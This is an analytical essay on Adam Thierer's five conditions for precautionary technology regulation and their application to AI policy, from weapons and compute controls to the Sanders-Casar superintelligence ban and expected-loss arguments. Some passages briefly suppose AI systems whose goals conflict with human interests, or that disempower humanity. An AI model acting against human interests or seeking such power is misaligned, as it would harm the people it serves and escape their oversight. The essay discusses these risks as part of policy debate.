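# Adam Thierer's five conditions for precautionary regulation and their use in AI policy

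## The default of permission and the five conditions for an exception

Adam Thierer is an American technology policy analyst who argues that people should be free to try new technologies without first asking a government for permission. He accepts that it can make sense to regulate a technology before it has done any damage if the harm it threatens is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. These five conditions come from the second edition of his short book *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), which deals mostly with drones, driverless cars, 3-D printing and data collection. He wrote it at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University in Virginia. Thierer, who later moved to the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, has since applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence, which some of his opponents fear could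 cause the kind of catastrophe his exception describes.

### The permission question

Thierer divides debates about technology by what he calls the "permission question," which is whether the creators of a new technology must get approval from public officials before they develop and release it. People who answer yes follow the precautionary principle. Thierer defines this as the belief that governments should hold an innovation back until its developers can prove it will do no harm to people or to existing laws, norms and traditions. This is a demanding version of the principle, since milder ones only allow officials to act before they have full scientific certainty. People who answer no favor permissionless innovation, the view that experiments should be allowed by default unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society. People deal with any problems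 later.

Thierer popularized the phrase "permissionless innovation" but did not coin it, and he has never found out who did. Some people credit Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral who liked to say that forgiveness is easier to get than permission, though she doesn't seem to have used the phrase. Vint Cerf, one of the engineers behind the internet, has used the idea to explain the internet's economic success.

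The internet is also Thierer's main example. Until around 1990, the US government barred its commercial use. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending commercial email over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal and could get the university into serious trouble. Web browsers, online shops and search engines followed within a few years of the ban's end. Thierer counts the years under the ban as an opportunity cost, meaning the benefits people give up when they choose one course over another. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can point to services that were never built. The example is a good one, but it is convenient for his argument because the ban was not meant to prevent deaths.

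Much of the disagreement is about who carries the burden of proof. The precautionary principle puts it on the developer, while Thierer puts it on whoever wants to restrict a technology in advance. In a law review article, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), he draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to argue that nobody can prove a negative. An innovator cannot show that a product will never hurt anyone, and a critic can always come up with some theoretical harm, so no innovation would be permissible if the innovator carried the burden.

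This argument works well against the demanding version of the principle, but less well against a regulator who asks for reasonable evidence of safety, as drug agencies do, since drug companies regularly meet that burden. (Thierer thinks the US drug agency's process is far too slow and costly, but that is a different complaint.) The same problem also faces anyone who must show in advance that a harm will come, because they too must prove something about an event that hasn't happened. How heavy that burden is depends on what counts as a compelling case, and the five conditions are the closest Thierer comes to defining one.

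### Safety through trial and error

Thierer thinks the default makes people safer, in addition to supporting economic growth. He takes the safety argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts trial and error with "trial without error", a rule under which nobody may try a thing until they know how it will turn out. Taken strictly, this rule permits nothing, because nobody ever fully knows the outcome in advance.

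A less strict precautionary rule still makes new things more expensive to try, so people try fewer of them. Wildavsky argued that some existing hazards persist only because nobody has tried the thing that would reduce them. A new drug may have side effects, but refusing it leaves people with the disease it could treat. He expected people to gain wealth, knowledge and practice in coping over many trials. He called the result resilience, and it helps against dangers that regulators could not have written rules for because nobody foresaw them.

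Thierer illustrates this with playgrounds. Many school and park administrators have removed tall climbing frames because they fear injuries and lawsuits. Ellen Sandseter, a Norwegian psychologist, thinks this is a mistake because children learn to master fear by facing it gradually. Studies have found that children who get hurt in a fall before age nine are less likely to fear heights as teenagers. Researchers who looked at 34 daycare centers concluded that strict safety codes had also made playgrounds duller, and that children may have exercised less as a result.

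The playground example also shows that the argument depends on failures being small enough to recover from. A fall hurts one child, who recovers, and the adults nearby learn something about climbing frames. Thierer himself quotes the journalist Tim Harford, who thinks people can adapt only if they trust that they could bear the consequences of failure. Wildavsky's argument does not support going ahead where a society could not bear those consequences, which is why it needs an exception for irreversible and catastrophic harm.

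### How the exception took shape

In the 2013 article, Thierer sets out a range of four responses to technological risk. They run from prohibition, through anticipatory regulation (such as licensing) and resiliency (education, labeling and similar help), to adaptation, where people learn to live with a risk. Hammers belong under adaptation. People smash their fingers with them and occasionally use them to commit murder, yet no government licenses them. Uranium belongs under prohibition because its unrestricted use could lead to catastrophic destruction or loss of life. Later in the article, he allows that prohibition or anticipatory regulation might be advisable in "certain limited circumstances", given evidence of clear harm or market failure, but he doesn't provide a list of conditions for this exception.

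The first edition of Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) has a chapter on the precautionary principle but no section on when precaution is justified. The closest he comes is a passing remark, in a discussion of online privacy, that laws have sometimes overridden the presumption in favor of experiment where the potential harm was "extreme in character" and directly threatened people's physical well-being. He was describing American law more than proposing a rule for it, and he thought such cases extremely rare.

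The first edition of Thierer's book didn't explain when preemptive regulation makes sense, and this was the main question readers asked him about it. He answered in the second edition with a new section, "When Does Precaution Make Sense?" The five conditions take up half a page there, in a book that argues mostly against precautionary regulation. Physical harm and catastrophe carry over from his earlier wordings, while timing and reversibility are new. The requirement of high probability seems to come from his insistence, throughout the 2014 edition, on actual rather than hypothetical harm.

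### The five pairs

In the 2016 edition Thierer presents the conditions as a table of opposites:

| Precaution might make sense when harm is | Precaution generally doesn't make sense when harm is |
|---|---|
| Highly probable | Highly improbable |
| Tangible (physical) | Intangible (psychic) |
| Immediate | Distant, or on an unclear timeline |
| Irreversible | Reversible or changeable |
| Catastrophic | Mundane or trivial |

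He adds almost no commentary, so a reader has to work out what each pair means from the cases he discusses elsewhere.

Thierer gives no figure for "highly probable". As an improbable harm, he has in mind something like what Americans feared during the panic over online predators in the mid-2000s. In 2006 a bill to ban social networking sites in schools and libraries won 410 votes in the House of Representatives but did not pass the Senate. Thierer cites an estimate that an American child's chance of being kidnapped and killed by a stranger is 0.00007 percent, or seven in ten million. He argues that vivid events come to mind easily and that people mistake this for likelihood. That is a fair point, but many of the risks that regulators argue about lie somewhere between seven in ten million and highly probable.

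Thierer uses "tangible" to mean physical and "intangible" to mean psychic. He usually targets the complaint that some new service is "creepy". If mere unease counts as harm, he argues, credible cost-benefit analysis becomes virtually impossible, because nobody can measure what the rule is supposed to prevent. Financial harm fits neither definition. In the 2014 edition, he grants that a leak of someone's financial records can threaten their property in a direct and quantifiable way, so the harm seems tangible even though it isn't physical.

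Thierer counts a harm's timing against precaution if the harm is distant or if its timeline is unclear. These differ, because a harm that everyone expects in fifty years is distant, while one that might come next year, in thirty years, or never has an unclear timeline. The timing of a danger that could arrive soon can therefore count against precaution just because nobody can predict when it will come.

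"Reversible or changeable" also covers both harms that people get used to and harms that can be undone. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, privacy advocates wanted to stop it from matching advertisements to the text of people's messages. By 2012 about 425 million people were using Gmail, and Thierer concludes that users had adapted their expectations of privacy. They may have, but a harm that people have adapted to has not necessarily been undone.

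The last pair, mundane and catastrophic, has the widest gap between its terms. A factory explosion that kills two hundred people is not mundane, but it is not a catastrophe on the scale of a whole society either. Thierer sets no threshold in deaths or dollars.

### How the conditions combine

Thierer's two examples of justified precaution are uranium and bazookas, which governments stop most people from owning. A nuclear explosion would be physical, irreversible and catastrophic, but it is not highly probable that any given owner of uranium would cause one, and it would not happen soon, since making a weapon takes time and skill. A bazooka could kill a busload of people, which is horrifying but much smaller in scale than a nuclear explosion. So either the examples meet fewer than five conditions, or Thierer reads the conditions more loosely, for instance by considering the chance that somebody,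 somewhere, would misuse these things if shops sold them to everyone. The second reading is reasonable, but it makes the probability condition much easier to satisfy. People also already know what uranium and bazookas can do, which is not true of a new technology.

The number of conditions varies too. The table has five, but in the sentence just above it Thierer writes of "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" harm, which leaves out probability. A few pages earlier he reserves precaution for "immediate and extreme threats to human welfare". Three pages after the table he lists only three conditions, "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic", and his 2023 study of AI for the R Street Institute also has three.

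That "or" affects how many combinations of the conditions justify precaution. Five yes-or-no conditions give 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and the table clearly covers only two, the one where a harm meets every condition and the one where it meets none. If precaution requires all five, only one combination qualifies, but if any one of immediate, irreversible or catastrophic is enough, as the "or" suggests, 28 qualify. These counts treat each condition as yes or no, although real harms can meet a condition to varying degrees.

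Thierer clearly wants exceptions to be rare, so requiring all five conditions is closer to his intentions, but his wording is less strict. He writes that precaution "might make sense" when the conditions hold, and that such a harm "could require at least a light version" of the precautionary principle. The other column includes the qualifier "generally". Treating the conditions as factors to weigh best fits both his wording and his examples. The more of them a harm meets, and the more fully, the better the case for acting early. The drawback is that two people can agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about whether it passes.

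Driverless cars are a good example of a technology that meets some of the conditions but not all. A fatal crash is physical and irreversible, and with enough cars on the road one is nearly certain to happen soon, but it isn't a catastrophe for society. Thierer wants the cars on the road because he thinks human drivers are worse. When he wrote, collisions killed more than 30,000 Americans a year, and driver error was the suspected main cause of over 90 percent of crashes. He decides the case by comparing driverless cars with human drivers, a comparison that none of the five conditions includes.

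Thierer calls the exception as a whole the "anti-catastrophe principle", a name he borrows from Sunstein. Sunstein had objected that the ordinary precautionary principle defeats itself, since regulations also create risks and the principle would therefore forbid them too. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed a narrower replacement. Where an outcome could be catastrophic and regulators cannot put a probability on it, they may give special weight to the worst case, as long as they also count the costs of the precaution. Thierer keeps the focus on worst cases and adds his own criteria. These fit the principle awkwardly, because Sunstein designed it for dangers of unknown likelihood, whereas Thierer requires a high likelihood in the first row of his table.

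Thierer makes one more allowance for caution, which doesn't depend on the table. Human cloning and genetic experimentation raise questions about human nature and about what one generation may do to the next. Thierer thinks the case for prudence is easier to make here because the subject is "the future of what it means to be human". He asks whether parents should be able to choose their children's traits, or at least screen out diseases, but he doesn't say what the law should be. The worry is largely moral, so it would probably count as intangible in the table. He limits the allowance by adding that few technologies bear directly on such questions. Still, he accepts that a deep enough concern can justify caution without meeting the five conditions, and he gives no rule for telling which concerns are deep enough.

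### What comes after the test

Even when a harm meets the conditions, Thierer wants a benefit-cost analysis before the government regulates. The 2014 edition describes how this works in the US federal government, where the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs oversees it. An agency states the problem and sets out the alternatives, which include doing nothing, leaving the matter to the states and relying on lawsuits. It then estimates the benefits and costs of each, in numbers where it can. Thierer complains that agencies often skimp on this analysis, and that the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, which handle much of technology policy, don't have to do it.

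Thierer also insists that the costs of regulation include forgone innovation. He is right in principle, but in practice the value of a product not yet invented is about as speculative as the harm from one not yet released. An analyst who rejects speculative estimates of harm should also be wary of estimates of forgone innovation.

It isn't clear how benefit-cost analysis relates to the table. Thierer introduces the analysis as the way to determine when precaution makes sense, but the table seemed to do that already. Perhaps the table is a rough guide to what the analysis will usually find. Thierer expects the analysis to come out against early regulation in general, unless every other option has failed, but a large enough harm could change that result.

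The next condition is feasibility. Governments have limited resources, some technologies are very hard to control, and an intervention can create new dangers. Thierer cites Sunstein's warning against averting one catastrophe by steps that risk another. He thinks doing nothing will often be the best course even after weighing these conditions, because people are good at finding their own ways around problems.

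When action is needed, Thierer wants officials to try remedies other than regulation first, such as education, labeling, industry codes and social pressure. After those, he looks to existing law. Under tort law, for instance, a firm can sell a dangerous product without permission, but it must pay for the damage if a court finds it liable, which gives it a reason to be careful. This assumes that after an accident there is still somebody to sue and enough money to compensate the victims. If legislators do pass a new technology law, he wants it to expire after eighteen months to two years unless they renew it.

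The default of permission and the five conditions apply only to governments. Thierer does not object when a company holds back a product over safety concerns or when parents keep certain devices out of the house, and he thinks such voluntary precaution may be far wiser than government precaution. His reason, given in 2013, was that people can compare the results when families and firms each handle a risk in their own way, but not when everyone must follow a single rule. He can therefore welcome a safety measure that a company adopts by choice while opposing a law that requires it.

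## What Thierer concludes about AI

Thierer would leave nearly all of AI under the default of permission. The clearest exception he allows is for weapons that pick out and attack targets without a human decision. He took this position in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, an essay posted on the Technology Liberation Front blog in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The essay lists the five conditions and then adds, after an "or", a harm "directly threatening to life and limb in some fashion". Read literally, that would let officials hold back driverless cars, since crashes kill people, but Thierer clearly doesn't want this. He writes that "the vast majority of AI-enabled technologies are not like this" and expects most failures of algorithms to be mundane and hard to foresee.

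### Weapons and policing

In the 2022 essay, Thierer thinks "killer robots" meet the test and that the precautionary principle is the right default for them. He is more guarded in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the R Street Institute. There he calls the risks of such weapons "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic" but says only that some degree of precautionary regulation "may be required".

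That phrase leaves out timing and probability. Timing is easy to establish because armies already use drones widely, but probability is harder. Thierer has in mind scenarios like those in the *Terminator* films, and he adds "to the extent that such risks are theoretically possible". Theoretical possibility is a much weaker standard than high probability, so he seems to let the size of the harm make up for its uncertain likelihood.

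Even here, Thierer doesn't call for a ban. He argues that the same research can serve both armies and hospitals, since a robotic exoskeleton that makes a soldier stronger could also help a paralyzed person walk. Some scholars think autonomous weapons would strike more precisely than frightened or angry humans and so kill fewer civilians. Others fear they would make wars easier to start. Thierer thinks nobody can know in advance whether the benefits will outweigh the harms. He puts most of his hope in constant discussion between governments and in soft law, meaning nonbinding standards and norms. He writes that these may be the only options available, even where stronger precaution is warranted.

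His other possible exception is policing. In 2022 he thought that police use of "certain algorithmic profiling techniques" might already satisfy the test, and in 2023 he wrote that pervasive automated policing with facial recognition may need precaution. He explains neither choice in detail, and policing fits the table poorly. A wrongful arrest is a physical harm, but constant surveillance mostly isn't. Neither is a catastrophe of the kind that uranium could cause.

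The police, like an army, are part of the government. People who dislike a company's product can stop using it, but they can't opt out of a police camera in the street. This may be why Thierer is more willing to accept precaution in these cases. Because both of his named exceptions concern government bodies, they would do little to restrain the private laboratories that worry AI-risk advocates (people who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should act first).

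### Bias, privacy and disinformation

Most complaints about AI concern things already happening. A hiring program may favor men, a chatbot company may leak private conversations, and a fake video may spread before an election. These harms can be probable and immediate, but few are catastrophic, and because they are not physical, they do not meet the "tangible" condition as Thierer defined it in 2016.

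Thierer also argues that officials can't regulate a risk until they have defined the harm, and that people disagree deeply about what counts as disinformation. His example is the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration tried to set up inside the Department of Homeland Security in 2022. Much of the fight over the board was about how it would define disinformation. Thierer expects such disputes to be worse between countries.

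This argument is persuasive for disinformation, where a government that writes the definition also gains power over its critics, but less so for bias. An auditor can compare how often a program rejects equally qualified men and women, and American law has long defined discrimination in hiring. Thierer himself relies on that law, so his case against new rules on bias has to be that existing law handles it well enough.

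He makes that case in *On "Pausing" AI* (2023), another Technology Liberation Front post, where he quotes an essay he wrote with Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Messerole of the Brookings Institution. They point out that civil rights and consumer protection laws already apply to algorithms, that agencies can recall defective products, and that some industries have their own regulators. Thierer's 2022 essay adds lawsuits over injuries and broken contracts, including class actions. For instance, if a bank's software rejects loan applicants because of their race, the applicants can sue the bank under the same law that would apply if a human loan officer had rejected them.

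He favors soft law for problems the law doesn't reach. He praises the draft risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, because it was meant to respond to new risks as they emerged instead of listing them all beforehand. Like Wildavsky, he thinks rules written in advance miss the harms nobody foresaw.

Thierer also thinks that rules become outdated. He cites a 2017 survey by Deloitte, a consulting firm, which found that the US government had never updated 68 percent of its federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, since some old rules still work well, and the civil rights laws he relies on are also decades old. Broad laws against bad outcomes probably stay useful longer than detailed technical instructions, which supports his preference for them, but the survey didn't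 test that.

A bigger weakness is that remedies after the fact depend on somebody noticing the harm. A job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that one was used, let alone that it was biased. Rules that require companies to test or disclose their systems are meant to fix this, and they are much milder than a ban. They don't clearly fit into Thierer's choice between permission and precaution.

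### Pauses, licenses and limits on computing power

In the 2023 study, Thierer describes drones and other robotic weapons as "tangible and trackable". He thinks governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, is a "far more open-ended" challenge because AGI depends on digital code, which is intangible.

In the 2016 table, "tangible" describes a harm, but in the 2023 study it describes the thing that officials would have to control. An AI system that killed people would do tangible harm whatever it was made of, so the intangibility of code does not show that AGI fails the tangible condition. It supports a separate objection, that governments couldn't enforce the controls even if the danger justified them.

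Thierer was responding to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Other people wanted developers to get a regulator's approval before building models above a certain size. Thierer reasons that all such proposals amount to controlling "compute", the computing power behind AI systems. He argues that this is harder than inspecting for uranium and centrifuges, which are rare and have few uses, because computers and data are everywhere and almost everything people do with them is harmless. He adds that some AI research needs only ordinary consumer hardware.

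He also expects rival states to refuse. In the same month as the letter, the British government published a plan to speed up the growth of its AI industry. It had recently set aside £900 million for computing facilities. US agencies had allocated $1.7 billion to AI research in 2022, about three times as much as in 2018. China was also investing heavily.

The history of arms control makes Thierer more pessimistic. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against land mines. Russia has already said it would not comply with a ban on killer robots. Thierer argues that a country that holds back while its enemies go ahead only replaces one danger with another.

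Enforcement would then require surveillance. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who thinks people cannot handle existential risks by trial and error, has suggested a system that could detect and stop destructive projects. Thierer replies that the system would have to monitor scientists everywhere in real time, that governments would never all agree to it, and that it could itself become a catastrophe. He sees more merit in some of Bostrom's other proposals, such as restricting key materials and assessing risks more carefully, at least for killer robots.

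The strength of this argument depends on what governments are trying to control. Anyone who has a finished model's files can copy them cheaply and send them across borders undetected. Training a leading model is easier to control because it takes huge numbers of specialized chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Thierer's source for the point about consumer hardware is an article from 2016, when the leading models were far smaller.

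His nuclear comparison is also less one-sided than he suggests. The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s but fewer than 14,000 when he wrote. He concedes that nobody can say how much of this success is due to treaties and how much to the cost of making the weapons. He assumes that cost won't limit AI in the same way, but it may limit the most powerful models. The treaties that some countries broke or refused to sign may still have restrained others, and Thierer himself thinks that agreements without enforcement can shape norms.

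The argument that controls on computing power can't work doesn't depend on the five conditions. Unworkable controls would fail even against a harm that meets all five, and if the controls can work, the argument gives no reason to think that AGI is safe.

### From the pause letter to export controls

Thierer once set AGI aside simply because he didn't expect it. In a July 2022 essay, republished on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he wrote that most experts considered claims about superintelligence "wildly overplayed" and saw no possibility of machines gaining human-equivalent knowledge any time soon, or perhaps ever. That forecast now looks much less plausible. His later arguments rely more on the drawbacks of government control and whether it could work.

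He has kept the test itself. He repeats all five conditions in *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, an undated interview on the R Street Institute's website, and again gives weaponized robots as an example of a genuinely harmful technology. The interview probably dates from 2025, because it describes 34 years of work and he started in 1991. He also calls limits on computing power a "war on computation" and counts 820 AI bills pending in the United States. That number reflects legislators' interest at the time, but most bills never become law.

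By then the states were among his main targets. In April 2025, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer proposed to a House committee that governments temporarily hold off on regulating AI. This is consistent with his earlier opposition to a pause on AI if the burden of proof lies with regulators, but an AI-risk advocate could reverse the argument and ask for a learning period before the next powerful model.

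Later that year, in testimony for a hearing on *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, he warned that strict European rules and excessive state and local mandates were squeezing American developers. At another House hearing, *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework. He argued there that the burden falls hardest on small companies because they struggle with the cost of compliance.

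In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, an R Street Institute essay from June 2026, Thierer rejects a new round of calls to nationalize AI. He links these calls to a warning from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that its new Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. He also rejects a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for the government to own half of the large AI companies. He prefers broad taxes or "generally applicable regulations", meaning rules that don't single out AI. His principles have always allowed companies to hold back a model voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

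The Trump administration intervened a few days later. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were subject to export controls, Mark Dalton recounts in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026). The company had to deny access to every foreign national, wherever they were. In a post quoted in *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called this "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem". They feared that unexplained orders would make companies delay new models. Their complaint was mostly about arbitrary power, so it would apply even to an order that prevented a real harm.

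Thierer also told Politico that the administration's supposedly voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models was "not voluntary at all", a remark that the R Street Institute reprinted in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). This is a problem for soft law, his own alternative, because soft law is voluntary only if a company can decline without being punished, and a government that can pull a product off the market doesn't need to write its demands into law. The same doubt applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which on paper is close to what Thierer recommends.

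In August he had discussed who should decide when a model is safe enough to release, with Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute and Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026), they considered whether existing law and liability could address harms without giving governments broad power over releases. They also discussed the importance of open models, which outsiders can download and run. Open models are a hard case for Thierer's remedies because a recall can't reach copies people already have.

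### The Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which the senator's office had announced on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill is almost the opposite of permissionless innovation. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere else.

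*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It is so broad that it might apply to models already on sale. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. Both definitions concern what a system can do, so officials would not have to show that harm was likely or imminent.

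Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill on September 28 in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They object to prison sentences of up to 20 years, to a new cabinet department that would monitor and control AI, and to a pause they call "indeterminate". The last objection is partly fair because nobody knows how long a new regulator would take, but Sanders and Casar say what would end the pause.

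Thierer and Thielman also see a contradiction in Sanders's wish to restrict AI while funding public programs from its profits. The two aims are in tension, but governments tax tobacco while discouraging smoking. They also suggest that the real purpose of his bills may be government control. Even if they are right, his motives have no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

To show what a pause would put at risk, they cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, which would be one of the largest private investments since the railroads. The figure is a good reason to weigh the potential losses from a pause carefully. It also weakens Thierer's claim that computing power is too hard to track, because construction on that scale is difficult to hide.

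Thierer and Thielman begin by arguing that the bill would damage innovation, competition, growth, national security and free speech. This damage would come from precaution, so it belongs in the benefit-cost analysis Thierer wants before any regulation. Their opening argument doesn't invoke any of the five conditions, which concern the danger from the technology. Some of the conditions are easy to apply to the bill's second definition. If an AI system did disempower humanity, the harm would be catastrophic and probably irreversible, and it would be tangible if the system used force. It is much harder to determine whether this is probable and how soon it could happen.

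## Must a catastrophe be probable before government acts?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that most experts who warn that AI could wipe out humanity do not claim that it probably will. These experts say that nobody knows how large the risk is or can rule it out. If a harm must be highly probable before precaution makes sense, their case fails on the first row of Thierer's table, however terrible the outcome. AI-risk advocates reply that the likelihood and size of a harm should be weighed together.

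### Probability times loss

This objection relies on expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose one technology has a 60% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and another has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $0.6 billion for the first and $10 billion for the second. The second technology fails the probability condition, yet a rule that halved its chance of causing the loss would be worth up to $5 billion. A rule that eliminated the first technology's risk would be worth only $0.6 billion.

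Thierer's method can therefore contradict itself. A $3 billion rule against the trillion-dollar danger would pass a benefit-cost analysis, but in the table the danger's low probability is a reason not to act. Just before the table, Thierer also writes that officials should ask whether a technology's downsides are "so potentially catastrophic" that experiments must stop, a question closer to benefit-cost analysis than to the table.

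The same arithmetic can also count against a rule. If a rule halves the chance of the trillion-dollar loss but costs $8 billion in forgone innovation, it costs more than its $5 billion benefit. An AI-risk advocate who has shown that the expected loss is large must still show how much a particular rule would reduce it, and at what cost. The benefit is arguably worth more than $5 billion, because people often pay extra to avoid a ruinous loss. Homeowners, for example, buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout.

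Governments already spend money on improbable catastrophes. Michael Frank, in CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* (2023), notes that NASA had been spending $150 million a year to find and track large asteroids. He thinks existential risk from AI deserves attention for the same reason, even if it is small. The comparison supports spending on research, but Thierer's conditions are about restrictions, and tracking asteroids doesn't restrict innovation. Frank warns that the wrong regulation would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and he suggests milder steps, such as requiring large AI companies to appoint a chief safety officer.

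### Extinction and the ruin argument

Dollars are a poor measure of the harm of extinction. Economists usually price a death by what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or what they will accept to slightly increase it, such as extra wages for a dangerous job. People make those choices expecting the rest of society to carry on. A price for extinction would also have to cover everyone who would otherwise have been born later. An analyst can defend almost any figure for those lives, and the figure chosen determines the result.

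Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that benefit-cost analysis doesn't work when an action risks ruin. Unlike ordinary harm, ruin is a loss that nobody can recover from, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and can't return to the game. Taleb and his colleagues treat harm that lasts forever as infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

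Their other argument, which holds even if the harm is finite, is that small risks of ruin add up because people who survive one tend to take it again. If a society runs a 1% risk of destruction every year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of ruin. An official who looked at each year separately might accept the risk every time. The same could happen if officials judged each new AI model on its own.

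The 63% figure assumes that the risk never falls. If it started at 1% a year and halved every decade as engineers learned, the total risk over the century would be about 18%. Thierer expects people to learn this way, and they often do learn from failures they survive. Taleb and his co-authors answer that evidence of ruin arrives too late to use. They also think uncertainty is a reason for more caution, because the less people know about a system that could ruin them, the worse its worst outcomes might be. Thierer draws nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2023 study, where he treats the difficulty of predicting technology as a reason against acting early.

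The version of the argument with infinite losses also counts against a ban, because a ban has some chance of contributing to extinction, for instance by preventing an invention that would have stopped a pandemic. If both choices carry an infinite expected loss, comparing expected losses can't show which is better.

Taleb and colleagues reserve precaution for harm that could spread across the whole world. They leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management because the damage from an accident stays local, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops. By their own figures, almost 90 percent of American corn was already genetically modified in 2014. They reject the argument that a danger can't be serious because it hasn't happened yet. That is sound reasoning about ruin, but it means only an extremely long safety record could change their minds. The argument about repeated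 risks is more useful for AI policy because it depends on an estimate of the risk, which people can dispute.

### When nobody can give a probability

There may be no reliable estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* argue that governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments already act on pandemics and climate change without precise probabilities.

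Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, recommends a rule called maximin. Under this rule, an official identifies the worst outcome of each policy and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of regulation is slower growth and the worst outcome of leaving AI unregulated is extinction, the official regulates. The official doesn't have to estimate the probability of either outcome. Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle, which Thierer adopted, follows similar reasoning.

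Whether maximin favors regulation depends on which worst cases the official considers. If regulation could end in a global dictatorship, maximin no longer clearly favors it. Tokson also limits the rule to a "nontrivial risk" of catastrophe, so the catastrophe must still meet a low threshold of probability. He accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it blocked were likely to outweigh the harms. He had in mind a modest California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The governor later vetoed it.

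Tokson thinks the probability is at least partly knowable. He suggests multiplying three estimates: the chance that someone builds AI more capable than humans, the chance that its goals then conflict with human interests, and the chance that this leads to extinction. There is some evidence for each step. AI systems already do things their designers didn't want, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. But multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. With illustrative chances of 40%, 20% and 10%, the risk of extinction is 0.8%. If each chance is twice as high, the risk is 6.4%, and the historical comparisons are too loose to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

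Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI. They hold that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires.

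The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. If states have a duty in this form, they can't wait until an AI catastrophe is highly probable, but they still have to show that a particular rule is worth its cost.

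### The case for a high threshold

Thierer and others who favor innovation by default reasonably answer these arguments by saying that a government that acts on mere possibilities can justify almost anything. Anyone can describe a way for a new technology to end the world. If a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is enough reason to act, it justifies banning computers as readily as requiring a safety test. Requiring high probability prevents this, but a lower threshold could too. Legislators could ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen and some evidence for each step, without requiring that a catastrophe be likely.

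Thierer also distrusts the estimates because people confuse vivid events with likely ones and some have an incentive to raise alarm. Alarming books sell, alarming research attracts funding, and companies exaggerate dangers when they have a remedy to sell. A public that worries about the wrong thing may then neglect more serious risks. These are good reasons to be skeptical of frightening claims, but biases and incentives can also lead people to understate risks. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people may dismiss the possibility too easily, and AI companies earn more if officials believe the risk is low.

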